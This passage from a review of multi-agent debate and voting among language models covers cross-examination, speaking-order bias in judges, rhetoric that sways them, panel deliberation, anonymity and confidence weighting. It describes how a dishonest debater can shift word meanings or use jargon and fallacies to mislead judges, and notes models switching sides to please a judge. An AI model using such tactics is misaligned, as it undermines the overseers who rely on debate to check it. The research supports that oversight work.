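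This kind of commitment resembles an independent round because each side records an answer before the exchange starts. But an independent round keeps participants from influencing each other's answers, while commitment stops a debater from changing its answer to escape an objection.

The experiment is also far simpler than a verbal debate. Pixels can't be false the way statements can, and a search program with full access to the judge chose the moves. The results therefore reflect near-perfect play against a judge whose mistakes both sides could predict.

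### Cross-examination

A debater who has committed to an answer can still be vague about the argument for it. Suppose B argues that the main work on a bridge will finish by mid-June, and that the bridge can reopen once the main work is done. If "main work" means only the road surface, it will finish by mid-June, but the bridge can't reopen until the railings and safety inspection are done. If it includes those, the bridge can reopen once the work is done, but that will be after mid-June. When A attacks either claim, B can choose the meaning that makes it true, and the judge may not notice the change.

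**Cross-examination** makes this harder by letting a debater question copies of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copies can't communicate and have no information about which claim is now under attack. A asks several copies of B whether "main work" includes the railings. If they all say no, A can attack the claim about reopening. If they all say yes, A can attack the date. If they disagree, A can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers a debater chooses to quote.

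Cross-examination uses separate answers inside an interactive protocol to check for consistency, not to take a vote. All the copies should give the same answer, so disagreement between them is a warning.

Cross-examination is easy to run with software, which can restore an earlier copy of a model, but people can only imitate it, for example by having teammates wait in another room. It also depends on clear questions, because copies of an honest debater might disagree about an unclear one, and a dishonest opponent could present the disagreement as evasion. It doesn't help when an argument is so long that the honest side knows it must be wrong but can't find the faulty step. Kenton and colleagues list debate with cross-examination among the protocols that researchers should test next.

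### Short debates and the order of turns

Some early experiments on judged debate left little room for rebuttal. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate difficult questions about long texts before human judges, first with one turn per side and then with two. If both sides write at once, neither can answer the other until the second turn. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Later work with skilled human debaters, who could quote from a text hidden from the judge, was more successful, so the number of turns was probably not the only obstacle.

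Kenton and colleagues tested the number and order of turns directly, with language models in every role. Three rounds were not significantly better than one. The judges' accuracy also did not differ significantly between simultaneous and sequential debate.

Average accuracy is a poor test of whether speaking order affects judges. Kenton and colleagues randomised which side had the correct answer, so the effects of a preference for one position can cancel out in the average. Suppose a judge would be right 70% of the time without any bias, and a preference for the second speaker adds or subtracts 10 points. The judge is then right 80% of the time when the true side speaks second and 60% when it speaks first, which still averages 70%. In the experiment with digits, average accuracy was 74.4% despite a difference of 14 points. Kenton and colleagues found that judges often preferred an answer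 because of its position, and more so in debates than in other procedures.

### When judges favour the first or the last speaker

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), a model judge strongly favoured the second speaker. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, debated 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In sequential debates, the second debater won significantly more than half the time in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The questions had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether this preference made the verdicts worse.

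How the debaters got their sides may explain part of the effect. Before each sequential debate, the researchers described the judge to one model as someone likely to disagree with its view, then let that model choose a side. The other model got the opposite side. The choosing model often switched sides to please the judge described to it, but the real judge had no such personality. Carro and colleagues also found that models were less persuasive when they argued against their own views. If the choosing model also tended to speak first, it may have lost because it had picked a side it couldn't defend well.

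This judge gave the same verdict on a question in about 86% of sequential debates, whoever was arguing. A debater on the side it usually chose therefore started with a large advantage.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite tendency among people. Each of its 369 participants read one debate about a detective story, in which one model accused the true culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each model had three turns. Participants were right 63% of the time when the model accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

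Participants chose the opening side 63% of the time when it was right and 59% of the time when it was wrong. Speaking order seems to have influenced them far more than which side was right. But the experiment used only four mystery stories, and the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story. The true side opened in two stories and spoke second in the other two. If the two stories in which it opened were easier, the same figures could appear without any effect of order. The large number of participants doesn't solve this problem, because the debates still covered only four stories.

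If both effects are real, the opener's task may explain the difference. In the detective debates, the participants hadn't read the story. The first speech told them what had happened, who was involved and which details to notice, so the second speaker had to correct an impression they had already formed. A moral dilemma is much shorter, and the judge presumably could read it from the start. The opener then has less to gain, while the second speaker makes the final reply, which nobody can answer.

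The way judges read the debates may matter too. People read the detective debates one turn at a time and had to remember the early speeches, while a model receives the whole transcript at once. Zhang and colleagues found that answers at the end of a prompt had the most influence on other agents, and the end of a transcript may similarly have the most influence on a model judge. Neither explanation has been tested directly, which would require showing the same debates, in both orders, to people and models.

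Neither habit plays a role in the digit experiment, because its judge received all the revealed pixels as one picture, with no sign of who had revealed them or when. The second player's advantage came entirely from having more information when choosing a move. First-speaker effects among agents who vote have another cause. The first agent to speak can change the other agents' answers, whereas an opponent assigned to a side has to keep it.

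Irving and colleagues suggest dealing with speaking order through simultaneous turns, two debates with the order reversed, or a handicap like the extra points that the second player receives in the game of Go. Reversing a sequential debate means running it again, since a reply makes no sense before the statement it answers, but a judge can read the speeches from a simultaneous debate in either order. Kenton and colleagues found that assigning positions at random was enough to keep average accuracy the same, but an individual verdict may still depend on the positions assigned.

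Simultaneous turns also allow rebuttal if the debate has several rounds, because each side can answer what the other wrote in the previous round. Only the two sides' final statements go unanswered.

### Persuasive style and the limits of rebuttal

Liu and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test whether rhetoric can mislead a judge. They rewrote one side's speeches to rely on jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated use of an early claim. This made participants an average of 8.6 points more likely to choose that side, whether it was right or wrong. The four techniques had similar effects, but there were too few participants to confirm the effect of any one technique separately.

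The result is a reason for caution about human judges, but it is weaker evidence about rebuttal. The researchers changed only one side's speeches, so the opponent was still answering the original argument and had no chance to point out the jargon or the fallacy. They also kept only rewritten debates that shifted the verdict of at least one of six models and shifted none the other way, so ordinary attempts at manipulation may work less well.

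Only 30% of participants could tell which side had used the technique, and they were less likely than the others to choose that side (48% compared with 63%). An opponent who pointed out the technique might help the others notice it, which would be easy to test by letting the opponent see the rewritten speech.

### Voting and deliberation among several judges

Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of several judges as one remedy for the biases of a single judge. Using several judges again raises the choice between separate answers and discussion, here among people or models who have all read the same debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests both separate answers and discussion.

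Working alone, judges first chose between two statements, then read the debate and chose again. In the deliberation groups, two to four people then discussed the question for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and each gave a final answer. The procedure is therefore independent-first for the judges. Debate raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, and after the discussion it was 62.2%. The percentages fit a total of 127 people, in which case one fewer person answered correctly after the discussion.

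The researchers calculated the voting results by recombining answers from people who had read a debate, with or without a later discussion, rather than by recruiting new groups. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident judges' votes counted for more, those figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Confidence was a useful guide, since people who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. But if there were 72 groups, which would fit the percentages, weighting the votes gave only two more correct answers than a plain majority.

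These figures don't show that voting beats deliberation, because the researchers scored votes per group and free deliberation per person. If three independent judges are each right 63% of the time, their majority is right about 69% of the time, even if each judge is no more accurate than the people who deliberated. A fair comparison would have the same groups vote before and after they talked.

The choice between the two ways of scoring also affects how much the debate appears to help. Suppose reading a debate raises each judge's accuracy from 45% to 60%. By the jury theorem, the accuracy of a majority vote of three independent judges then rises from about 43% to 65%, a gain of 22 points instead of 15. This effect may explain part of the larger gain that the paper reports for voting.

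The researchers also had individual people discuss the statements with two models, each defending one of them. Participants' accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. For model-only panels, the results depended on which models were included and whether they had to agree.

| Judges | Rule for the discussion | Scored per | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
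| Groups of people | no need to agree | person | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person with two models | no need to agree | person | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Three copies of one model | must agree | group | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies of one model | no need to agree | judge | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | no need to agree | judge | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The model judges were accurate only about half the time because of how the researchers set up the panels. The researchers told some judges in advance to hold a true general belief about the topic and others to hold a false one, such as that nobody has ever built a working supersonic aircraft. Each debate went to two panels. Judges with the true belief outnumbered those with the false belief by one on one panel and were outnumbered by one on the other. If judges follow the majority, they lose as many correct answers on one panel as they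 gain on the other, and average accuracy barely changes.

When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judged in panels of three and didn't have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the rates were 53.8% for the minority and 5.1% for the majority.

Forcing judges to agree reduced accuracy mainly on panels where the majority held the true belief. A vote after the debate would have been right on 92.6% of these panels, but their agreed verdicts were right on only 81.9%. On panels where the majority held a false belief, forced agreement raised accuracy only from about 5% to 6%, assuming the two kinds of panel were equally common. Voting on the judges' separate answers was also more accurate overall than forced agreement, and these two scores can be compared fairly because both are per group.

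Copies of one model were also more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. On panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On mixed panels of the same size, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Among the copies, the false beliefs may have been more persuasive, or the judges with false beliefs may have followed their instructions more strictly.

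In the table, only the mixed panels have a statistically significant gain from discussion, but the reason is unclear because their judges differed in both model and invented background. The gain is also measured per judge, and as in the debates among copies of GPT-4o, individual accuracy can rise because judges join a majority that was already right, which doesn't change the panel's verdict. The researchers didn't test voting on mixed panels, so a vote taken before the discussion might have done just as well.

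## Rules for the discussion that follows the independent round

Once every agent has recorded an answer, an organiser has to decide whether to hold a discussion, what the agents may see of each other's work, and how much weight each answer carries. Few studies compare these rules with a majority vote that uses the same number of tokens. A fair test needs that comparison because the tokens used for discussion could instead produce more separate answers.

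### Hiding who wrote what

In most debates among models, the prompt tells each agent which answer is its own and which came from a peer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested the effect of removing these labels. Five copies of a model answered alone, and each then read its own answer and that of one peer. When the two differed, the researchers counted how often the agent adopted the peer's answer and how often it kept its own.

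Their theory extends the counting model of debate, in which an agent adds weight to each answer it reads. The gap between the two rates is then

Gap = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (weight given to a peer − weight given to itself)] / total weight

Copies of one model are equally likely to start with either answer, so the first difference averages to zero. Any lasting gap comes from the second difference, which should disappear when the labels are removed.

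On professional medicine questions with labels, Qwen2.5-32B followed its peer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own answer in 19.2%. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%. Labels pushed agents towards their peers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test, but removing the labels didn't always restore the balance. On the medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B went from favouring its peer by 15 points to favouring itself by 16.

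For Qwen on the same questions, anonymity made agents 64.3% less likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, and 14.9% less likely to correct a wrong answer. If agents followed their peer 80% of the time without anonymity, whether the peer was right or wrong, then with anonymity they would give up 29% of their right answers and correct 68% of their wrong ones.

Anonymity uses no extra tokens, but it hides useful information if the organiser knows that one agent is stronger than the rest. The main results are switching rates, so they don't show whether the group's vote improved. The agent's own answer should probably stay in the prompt, even without a label, since Ni and Zou found that one small model gave in far more often when its earlier answer was left out.

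### Sending reasons instead of counts

Reasons are meant to give agents something to check, and in Rowe and Wright's Delphi experiment they worked better than averages. But bad reasons also persuade language models.

Hao and colleagues tested this by having one peer send the same wrong answer in four forms. The prompt told the agent it had given the right answer earlier. The rates are higher than in an ordinary debate because the 500 cases are ones where GPT-4o seemed vulnerable.

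| What the peer sent | GPT-4o accepted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted it | Qwen3-Plus accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and general text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Empty text made GPT-4o more likely to accept the answer and DeepSeek less likely, while a plausible argument persuaded all three models most. Length may explain some of the longer messages' effect. Reasons are safer when they include something the reader can verify, such as a quotation from a document or a line of calculation. They also take more computation, and in Hao and colleagues' main experiment they hardly changed the majority vote.

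### Confidence and varied first answers

A confidence score lets a well-founded answer count for more than a guess. Zhu and colleagues have each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10 and add this to the counting model, where α₁ is the agent's weight on the correct answer and S is its total weight. With the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

New belief = (α₁ + confidence behind correct answers) / (S + confidence behind all answers)

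The earlier agent, with weights of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, keeps its belief of 0.6 when it reads three right answers and two wrong ones that all count equally. If the answers are instead weighted by confidence, with 0.9 for the right ones and 0.6 for the wrong ones, its new belief is (3 + 2.7)/(5 + 2.7 + 1.2), or 0.64. If those confidences are swapped, its belief falls to 0.56. Zhu and colleagues argue that expected belief therefore rises when confidence is informative, rather than staying flat as it does in ordinary debate.

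Whether confidence is informative depends on the model. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B how sure it was of its answers to a set of hard questions, it gave a right answer a higher score than a wrong one only 57.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Training the model with a reward that is highest when stated confidence matches accuracy raised the figure to 75.4%. The same training raised it from 64.4% to 76.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

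A second stage of training taught the agents to use each other's confidence scores. At first, they learned to skip the discussion and give an answer, so the researchers added a reward for expressions such as "I agree" and "skeptical". These expressions show that an agent has mentioned its peers, but not that it has weighed their confidence.

The paper's other proposal is to draw ten answers from the model and start the debate with a set of five that has as many distinct answers as possible. Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, didn't produce this variety, and Qwen often just repeated the same answer in another language. With the selection rule, the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen. But the average number of distinct answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61, so about three quarters of the added answers would have to be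 correct to explain the gain. That is surprising for answers rare enough to be missing from an ordinary sample of five.

Choosing varied answers also distorts the first vote. If seven of ten samples give 595 and the other three give three different wrong answers, a varied selection of five includes all three wrong answers and only two copies of 595. An organiser who selects for variety should count the votes of all ten samples first.

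The table averages accuracy over the six main sets of questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate from varied first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Both changes | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Training that rewarded correct answers but not calibrated confidence, combined with varied first answers, reached 74.0% and 70.0%, so confidence itself seems to add one or two points. But the comparison with voting is uneven, because five agents answering in five rounds produce 25 answers and the varied start requires five more, while the vote uses only five. Zhu and colleagues don't report a vote that uses the same number of tokens.

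### Limiting who reads whom

If every agent reads every other agent, a lone dissenter faces the whole majority at once. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to decide after each round which peers each agent may read. During a debate, the program uses measures of how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are, without access to the correct answer. A second program adjusts how random each agent's next answer will be. Both programs learn from whether the group's final answer is right, and the language models don't change.

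One of their examples asks how many loops a physics diagram contains, given a formula with the factor 1/(4π)⁶. One agent correctly answered three, and two answered six. In the next round, the program showed the correct agent none of its peers' responses but showed the other two all of them. One of those two rechecked the formula, found that each loop contributes 1/(4π)², and switched to three. The other switched a round later. The program can't tell which answer is right, but it may have learned to shield an agent that disagrees with the rest from their responses while still showing them its argument.

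This study includes votes that used about as much compute as the group discussions. Each group had three agents and ran for three rounds, and the figures are averages over four sets of math problems and four sets of other questions. The 16 answers in the larger vote all came from one persona, while each group mixed three.

| Method, with GPT-4o mini | Math | Tokens per math problem | Other questions | Tokens per other question |
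|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of three | 55.5% | 2,000 | 68.9% | 1,700 |
| Vote of 16 | 59.7% | 11,100 | 70.3% | 9,300 |
| Ordinary debate | 56.9% | 22,200 | 69.6% | 19,500 |
| Debate with selected peers | 65.1% | 11,100 | 75.0% | 8,400 |

The strongest result for any of these rules is a lead of about five points over a vote with similar token use, though the larger vote was slightly ahead on grade-school math. The program has to be trained on questions with known answers, which took three to five hours on one graphics card. A program trained on math also improved on ordinary debate on other questions, though by less. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, selecting peers raised average math accuracy from 49.3% under ordinary debate to 62.6%, but that test did not include a majority vote.

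Fixed limits are simpler but less reliable. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared full and sparse links among five copies of a model without debate training. Sparse links raised average math accuracy from 52.9% to 53.5% for one Qwen model but lowered it from 33.6% to 31.3% for a smaller one.

### Opening a discussion only when needed

Yoa and colleagues' system adds other agents only when the first agent, the leader, seems uncertain of its answer. It adds a critic if the probability of any word in the answer falls below a threshold, or if the leader's probabilities are spread too widely over alternatives. The leader then revises its answer. If it still seems uncertain, the system adds a supporter and then possibly an expert.

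Word probabilities are a useful but far from perfect signal of whether an answer is right. In 2,000 answers to math problems by two models, accuracy was 85.5% when every word of the answer had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% when the least certain word was below 0.50. About one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong, and those errors would not be discussed under a rule that triggers discussion only when confidence is low.

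On 500 math problems, a vote over seven answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens per problem. A single run of the leader system scored 87.2% with 1,100 tokens. A vote over five runs of the leader system scored 88.0% with 5,400 tokens, nearly the same number as the seven-answer vote. That 1.6-point lead amounts to eight problems, so the evidence for saving tokens is more convincing than the evidence for higher accuracy.

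The method needs access to word probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. A panel with sealed answers can instead discuss only the questions on which its members disagree. Hao and colleagues did this with their five agents, whose first answers differed on only 21% of the questions. This rule leaves unanimous mistakes undiscussed, and in Liu's panel of four models these were common on graduate-level science.

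### Training models for debate

Language models usually learn to solve problems alone, so they are not used to weighing two conflicting solutions. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu and colleagues had a model answer each training problem eight times. They then showed it one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, in random order, and asked it to consider both and answer again. The training rewarded correct answers at both stages.

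To explain why this should help, they add a term to the counting model for the agent's own critique of what it reads. If δ is the extra weight that the critique puts on the right answer, beyond what the agent's current belief would predict, then

Expected new belief = old belief + δ / (S + C)

The agent adds weight C in each round, so S grows and the same δ has less effect each time. With δ = 0.3, C = 6 and a starting S of 5, belief rises by 0.027 in the first round, 0.018 in the second and 0.013 in the third. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike, which weakens the final vote. On three of the four test sets, accuracy did rise in the early rounds and then fall.

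Five copies of Qwen3-8B with ordinary training scored 54.2% in a first vote and 53.6% after one round of debate, averaged over four sets of math problems. With debate training, they scored 56.7% and 61.6%. Part of the improvement could come from the extra training answers that debate training generates.

Liu and colleagues don't report a vote that used as many tokens as the debate, but their other results allow a rough comparison. On the largest set, a vote over four answers from the debate-trained model scored 88.4%, while the debate, which produces ten answers, scored 88.2%. On the other three sets, a vote over 32 answers beat the debate by 2 to 6 points, though it probably used more tokens. The training clearly improved the debate, but it may have made voting just as good as debating.

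### Does resistance to peers also block correction?

A common objection to protecting agents from their peers' influence is that a stubborn agent also keeps its mistakes. How much this matters depends partly on whether peers usually help or harm. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and that agents that resisted in the first round resisted less after the second. Hao and colleagues found at least as many good changes as bad ones in all eight of their combinations of model and test, although the difference was clear in only one.

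Hao and colleagues also tested a prompt that encouraged independence, using it in the 20% of cases where an agent seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. When they instead used the answer key to pick agents that were right and at high risk of giving way, the same prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points. Encouraging independence therefore helps agents that are already right, but an organiser doesn't know which ones those are.

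Other rules had more selective effects. The rows below use different definitions and models, so only the two changes within each row are comparable.

| Rule | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for independence (GPT-4o) | down 1.4 points | down 2.1 points |
| Reasons added to answers (GPT-4o) | up from 24% to 32% | up from 33% to 40% |
| Hidden identities (Qwen2.5-32B) | down by 64.3% | down by 14.9% |
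| Links chosen by stated confidence (Qwen3-8B) | down from 40% to 20% | down from 73% to 70% |
| Links chosen by a trained program (Qwen3-8B) | down from 40% to 16% | up from 73% to 87% |

The objection holds for a general instruction to resist, which blocks good and bad influence alike. It is much weaker against rules that change what an agent sees. Reasons made GPT-4o more open to good and bad influence by about the same amount.

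The last two rows, from Wu and colleagues, cover only agents in the minority. Neither rate measures how often members of the majority switch, which is the only way a wrong vote becomes right. Protecting a correct minority keeps its argument available but does not by itself correct the vote.

### A worked protocol for five agents

The following protocol combines parts of these designs. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested the combination.

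1. **Sealed answers.** Five agents, preferably running different models, each submit an answer, a confidence score, and their evidence with its source. A program stores the submissions and takes the first vote. If the agents hold different documents, the organiser pools these before anyone gives a verdict.
2. **Trigger.** Discussion opens if the answers differ or if average confidence is below a threshold, which the organiser has set using past questions with known answers. It also opens for a small random sample of the remaining questions, to show how many errors the trigger misses.
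3. **Exchange of reasons.** The program removes names, vote counts and confidence scores, lists each piece of evidence once, and shuffles the list separately for each agent. Every agent's own reasons stay on its list without a label. There is only one exchange.
4. **Sealed second answers.** Each agent answers again in private. If it has changed its answer, it names the evidence or the error that changed its mind. The prompt doesn't ask for agreement, because agents withheld more dissent when told that their team valued it.
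5. **Record of both votes.** The program publishes the first and second votes, with every change and the reason for it. The organiser decides in advance which vote counts. The first is the default unless discussion has corrected more votes than it has spoiled on past questions.

Suppose the panel must say whether the bridge repair will finish by the end of June. A and E say "late", while B, C and D say "on time". A cites the contractor's notice, B and C cite the same progress report from April, and D and E rely on how similar repairs have gone. The first vote is three to two for "on time", and the split triggers a discussion. Each agent now reads the notice, the report (listed once) and the two arguments from similar repairs. B and D switch to "late" because of the notice, and C keeps its answer. The second vote is four to one for "late". If the notice later turns out to concern another bridge,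 the organiser can see from the record that both switches depended on it and go back to the first vote.

The experiment by Hao and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many tokens discussion uses. Exchanging reasons took about 16,600 extra tokens per disputed question, equivalent to 24 more single answers. Averaged over all questions, including those that needed no discussion, the whole procedure used as many tokens as ten single answers per question. An organiser should therefore compare the second vote with a vote over ten sealed answers, as well as with the first vote of five.
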